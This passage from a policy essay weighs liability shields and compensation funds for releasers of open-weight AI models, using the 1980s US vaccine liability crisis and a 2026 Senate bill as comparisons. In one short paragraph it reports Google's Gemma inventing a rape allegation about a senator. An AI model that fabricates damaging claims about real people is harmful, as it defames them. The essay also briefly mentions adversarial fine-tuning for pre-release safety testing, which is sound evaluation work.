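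The patient would benefit only if the app had gone through a sandbox, and the firm almost certainly wouldn't benefit. A shorter paper, *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025), leaves open whether the scheme should eventually replace lawsuits and how the state and industry should divide the cost. Tran's argument applies poorly to open-weight models, because no government supervises a typical release and publishing the weights ends whatever control a sandbox provided. It would apply better if a government tested models and approved their release, because people injured by an approved model could then say that the state had accepted the risk on their behalf.

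Haykel's hybrids combine these arrangements, for example by blocking suits by users but not by bystanders. Haykel's pilot fund for AI agents that handle money could include agents built on open weights, but it would not cover the patient or the firm, because neither lost money in an unauthorised transaction.

Several of these schemes suit the patient, but none suits the firm well, and none would compensate both by the same route.

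### What drove vaccine makers out

Supporters of a liability shield for releasers often cite the American vaccine shortage of the 1980s. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023) report in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* that lawsuits against three makers of the combined DTP vaccine rose from four in 1980 to 73 in 1984, and that the average claim grew from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986 only two companies still made DTP for the American market, and the polio and combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccines had one maker each. Lederle, one of the two DTP makers, charged about $11 a dose and set aside $8 of it for lawsuits.

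Medical societies told doctors to delay some booster doses because the whooping cough vaccine was so scarce, according to The Bulwark's *RFK Jr. Could Blow Up the Vaccine Industry With One Simple Move*. Breakdowns at one factory had made the shortage worse, but the companies that left the market blamed the cost of liability.

Accounts of the crisis sometimes exaggerate that cost. The Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026) puts it at more than $3.2 billion in the first few years. Multiplying 73 lawsuits by $46.5 million gives $3.4 billion, so the article's figure probably reflects what claimants demanded, and companies would have paid far less. Still, a manufacturer that earned a few dollars on each dose could not ignore demands of that size.

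Liability wasn't the only reason companies left. *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine*, a Reason article that defends the shield, reports that the number of vaccine makers fell from 26 in 1967 to 17 in 1980, before the surge in DTP suits, and to eight by 1996, eight years after the VICP opened. Regulation had become more expensive, and other drugs earned more than vaccines. Vaccine lawsuits began increasing in the 1970s, so they may explain some of the earlier departures, but they can't explain why companies kept leaving after 1988.

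Kim and colleagues tried to measure the shield's effects by comparing four childhood vaccines that the 1986 Act protected with eleven that it did not, using records from 1980 to 1995. Annual output of the protected vaccines rose by about four million doses more than that of the others, mostly after a delay of some years. The researchers found no clear effect on prices or on the number of clinical trials, which they used as a measure of investment in new vaccines.

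They also studied Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, which had begun to pay for hepatitis B and flu vaccines. That change raised output by as much as 20 million doses a year and added about three clinical trials a year for each type of vaccine. They estimated that paying for vaccines had three to six times the effect of protecting their makers. Both results are imprecise because each affected group had only four vaccines, and a growing market for flu vaccine could explain part of the Medicare result. Still, the comparison suggests that a government may get more of a useful product by buying it than by protecting its makers. For open-weight models, the equivalent would be grants to universities that build and test them.

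### The bill to end the vaccine shield

The U.S. Senate's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026), introduced in February by Republican senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee, would keep the VICP but once again let injured people sue vaccine makers at any time, whether or not they had applied to the programme. It would also repeal the provision that blocks claims over a vaccine's design, and remove COVID-19 vaccines from the law that protects emergency products from lawsuits.

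Under the bill, a person who wins damages or settles cannot claim from the programme, and a person who receives an award from the programme cannot sue. A claimant who fails by one route could still try the other. The bill also repeals the 90-day period in which claimants can now reject an award and go to court, so someone with a promising lawsuit would have to withdraw their claim from the programme before it reached a decision.

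Paul calls the present system "cronyism", and Lee argues that it denies people their constitutional right to a jury. PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the bill could threaten access to vaccines. Its spokesman added that the VICP "doesn't shield manufacturers from liability", which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decision that nobody can sue over a vaccine's design. The Immune Deficiency Foundation's *Protecting All Americans from Infectious Diseases* argues on behalf of patients with weak immune systems, who depend on other people being vaccinated. It predicts higher prices and slower compensation, with no gain in safety.

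Reason's main evidence is LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine that never had the liability shield. The Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine, which was 76% effective, in 1998. The VICP did not cover it because federal officials had not recommended it for routine use. In 1999, a law firm sued on behalf of 121 people who blamed it for arthritis and other conditions. Regulators found no proof that it was dangerous, but the manufacturer withdrew it in 2002 and later settled, paying $1 million in legal fees and nothing to the claimants.

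The manufacturer blamed poor sales, but reports of the lawsuit would have put patients off, so the two explanations are hard to separate. LYMErix shows that lawsuits with weak evidence can hurt a useful product, but it is one case, and many medicines without liability protection remain on sale.

A compensation fund running out of money could deter companies as much as losing their protection from lawsuits. David Dodd, who heads the vaccine developer GeoVax Labs, told KFF Health News that the end of the compensation fund "would impact decisions to proceed or not to proceed". A bad year could likewise empty an AI fund that protected releasers from lawsuits, and lawmakers might then restore the right to sue over models that releasers could no longer withdraw.

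### Would liability stop open release?

Clear examples of liability changing a decision to release weights are hard to find, perhaps partly because companies seldom publish their lawyers' advice. The public examples mostly point to other causes. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the European Union, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its dispute was with data protection regulators rather than injured people. A year later OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019 to run more safety tests, then released it in August 2025.

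In the autumn of 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's open-weight model, had defamed her by inventing a rape allegation about her. Google removed Gemma from its public AI Studio website, where people could chat with it, but kept it available to developers and left the weights public.

Tran, who supports a compensation scheme, concedes that existing liability rules have "not yet demonstrably impeded innovation" in AI. Tran argues for acting early because other industries suffered before lawmakers adapted the rules. That is a fair reason to prepare a liability shield, but a weak reason to adopt one before anyone knows what it would preserve.

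The vaccine crisis is also an imperfect comparison. When a manufacturer stopped making DTP, the supply fell immediately. If every university stopped releasing models, people could keep using the existing ones for years. The loss of new models would build up gradually, which would give lawmakers time to respond.

Volunteers and universities have the best case for protection now. A releaser that earns nothing from a model has no revenue to set against even a small legal risk. A 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend has an average cost of $5,000, and a cautious university lawyer might refuse to allow the release even though the university would probably win. A large company that gives away model weights to sell cloud services can treat the same risk as a business expense and insure against it.

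Lawmakers could therefore limit the shield to non-commercial releasers and to injuries that the fund pays for. The patient could still sue the app's maker, and the person at home would claim from the fund instead of suing the university. In Europe, where the product liability directive already exempts such releasers, the shield would matter only for negligence suits under national law.

Courts could also protect open release without a shield by changing how they judge carelessness. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula, under which a defendant was negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss was greater than the burden of preventing it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social value of AI:

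- negligent if P × L > B + U

P is the probability, L the loss, B the burden and U the usefulness of the innovation to society. As it stands, the change would excuse too much. An app maker that skips $300,000 of checks that would have prevented $400,000 of harm is negligent under the ordinary formula. Under the changed formula, it would not be negligent if the app had a social value of $1 million, even though the app would have been just as useful with the checks.

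The formula works better if U includes only the benefit that a precaution would destroy. The dosing checks would destroy none, so U would be zero and the maker would stay liable. Keeping the weights private would destroy most of the public benefit of releasing them, so U would be large and a court would seldom find publication itself careless. If the model could help someone make a weapon, the expected loss might still exceed U, and the court should then find publication careless.

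### Conditions for protection

A government can offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for precautions. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe a fund that the law professor Tracy Pearl proposed for crashes involving self-driving cars. Manufacturers could join only if they paid their share of a sales tax, shared data and took part in a programme to improve their designs. American oil pollution law works similarly. It limits what a shipowner owes for a spill, but the owner loses that limit if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, or if the owner failed to report it or help with the clean-up.

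Offering releasers protection from lawsuits in return for meeting conditions works only if they want the protection. If a hobbyist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of facing a $500,000 lawsuit, protection is worth about $50 to them. For a large company with a 2% chance of losing $100 million, it is worth $2 million. A foreign laboratory with no assets the courts can reach would pay almost nothing for it. If the conditions cost $1 million to meet, only the large company has a financial reason to accept.

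Whatever the conditions are, a releaser's failure to meet them should affect only its own protection, not the victim's award. The patient cannot know whether a university filed the right form, and a fund that refused claims on that ground would leave people harmed by the least careful releasers without compensation.

**Testing before release** is the most valuable condition, because it applies while the releaser can still change its mind. Testers have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and measured what that version could do. Volunteers cannot afford work like that, so a host or public agency could run a short automatic test for them and reserve the expensive tests for models capable enough to need them.

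**Documentation** remains somewhat useful after a model is released. If a university states that it never tested its model on drug doses, an app's maker can't plausibly claim to have relied on the university for that testing, which would help the fund in a recovery action. The releaser could also deposit a copy of the weights with the fund, so that investigators could compare it with the model inside an app. But a modifier can publish a new version without the warnings, and the person using the app at home may never read them. Documents such as the safety protocol and transparency report that Illinois's SB 3444 would require are easy to produce and don't prove that anyone did the tests well.

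**Incident reporting** is the one condition that applies mainly after release. A releaser can report only the incidents it knows about, and hosts, app makers and the fund will often learn of them first. The fund should therefore tell the releaser about claims that involve its model, so that the releaser can warn users and publish a correction. A releaser should not lose protection because of what it honestly reports, since the next releaser would then stay silent. The oil law penalises failure to report, which is the better rule.

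**Staged release** lets outsiders find faults before the release becomes irreversible. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, smallest first, and watched for misuse in between. A company can now offer a model through its own servers for some months before releasing the weights, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The condition has no effect after the last stage, and a leak can end the staging early, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. A volunteer without servers could at most share the weights with a few testers first.

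**Loss of protection for recklessness** applies after the harm but is meant to influence the decision to publish. By itself, it would give releasers a reason not to test, because a releaser that has never looked for a danger can say it didn't know of one. Lawmakers could avoid this by treating a large company's failure to run the required tests as reckless in itself. They should also say that a releaser is not reckless just because strangers remove safeguards in ordinary ways, or releasers would lose protection in nearly every case of misuse. The hobbyist in claim A would lose protection under any sensible definition, since the whole purpose of the fine-tuning was to make sexual images.

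| Condition | Use once the weights are public | Volunteer | Large company | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | None for existing copies; results can guide warnings | Free automatic test | Full tests with safeguards removed | Outside test of the published weights |
| Documentation | Useful while it stays with the model | Short standard form | Detailed record and a deposited copy | Importing business supplies what is missing |
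| Incident reporting | Good for warnings and corrections | Pass on serious complaints | Staffed reporting channel with deadlines | Importing business reports |
| Staged release | None | Exempt | Hosted trial first | Hard to require |
| Loss of protection for recklessness | A sanction, but no repair | Only for knowing or deliberate danger | Also for skipping required tests | Little effect without local assets |

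The last column depends on businesses that the government can reach. A Chinese laboratory may have no interest in an American or European shield, but the maker of a dosing app in Lyon or Chicago cares about its levy and its exposure to recovery actions. The government could charge that maker a lower levy if the model it chose had passed an independent test, which anyone can run because the weights are public. Laboratories that wanted commercial users abroad would then have a reason to meet the standard. The discount would not influence the intruder in claim B, who can run an untested model at home.
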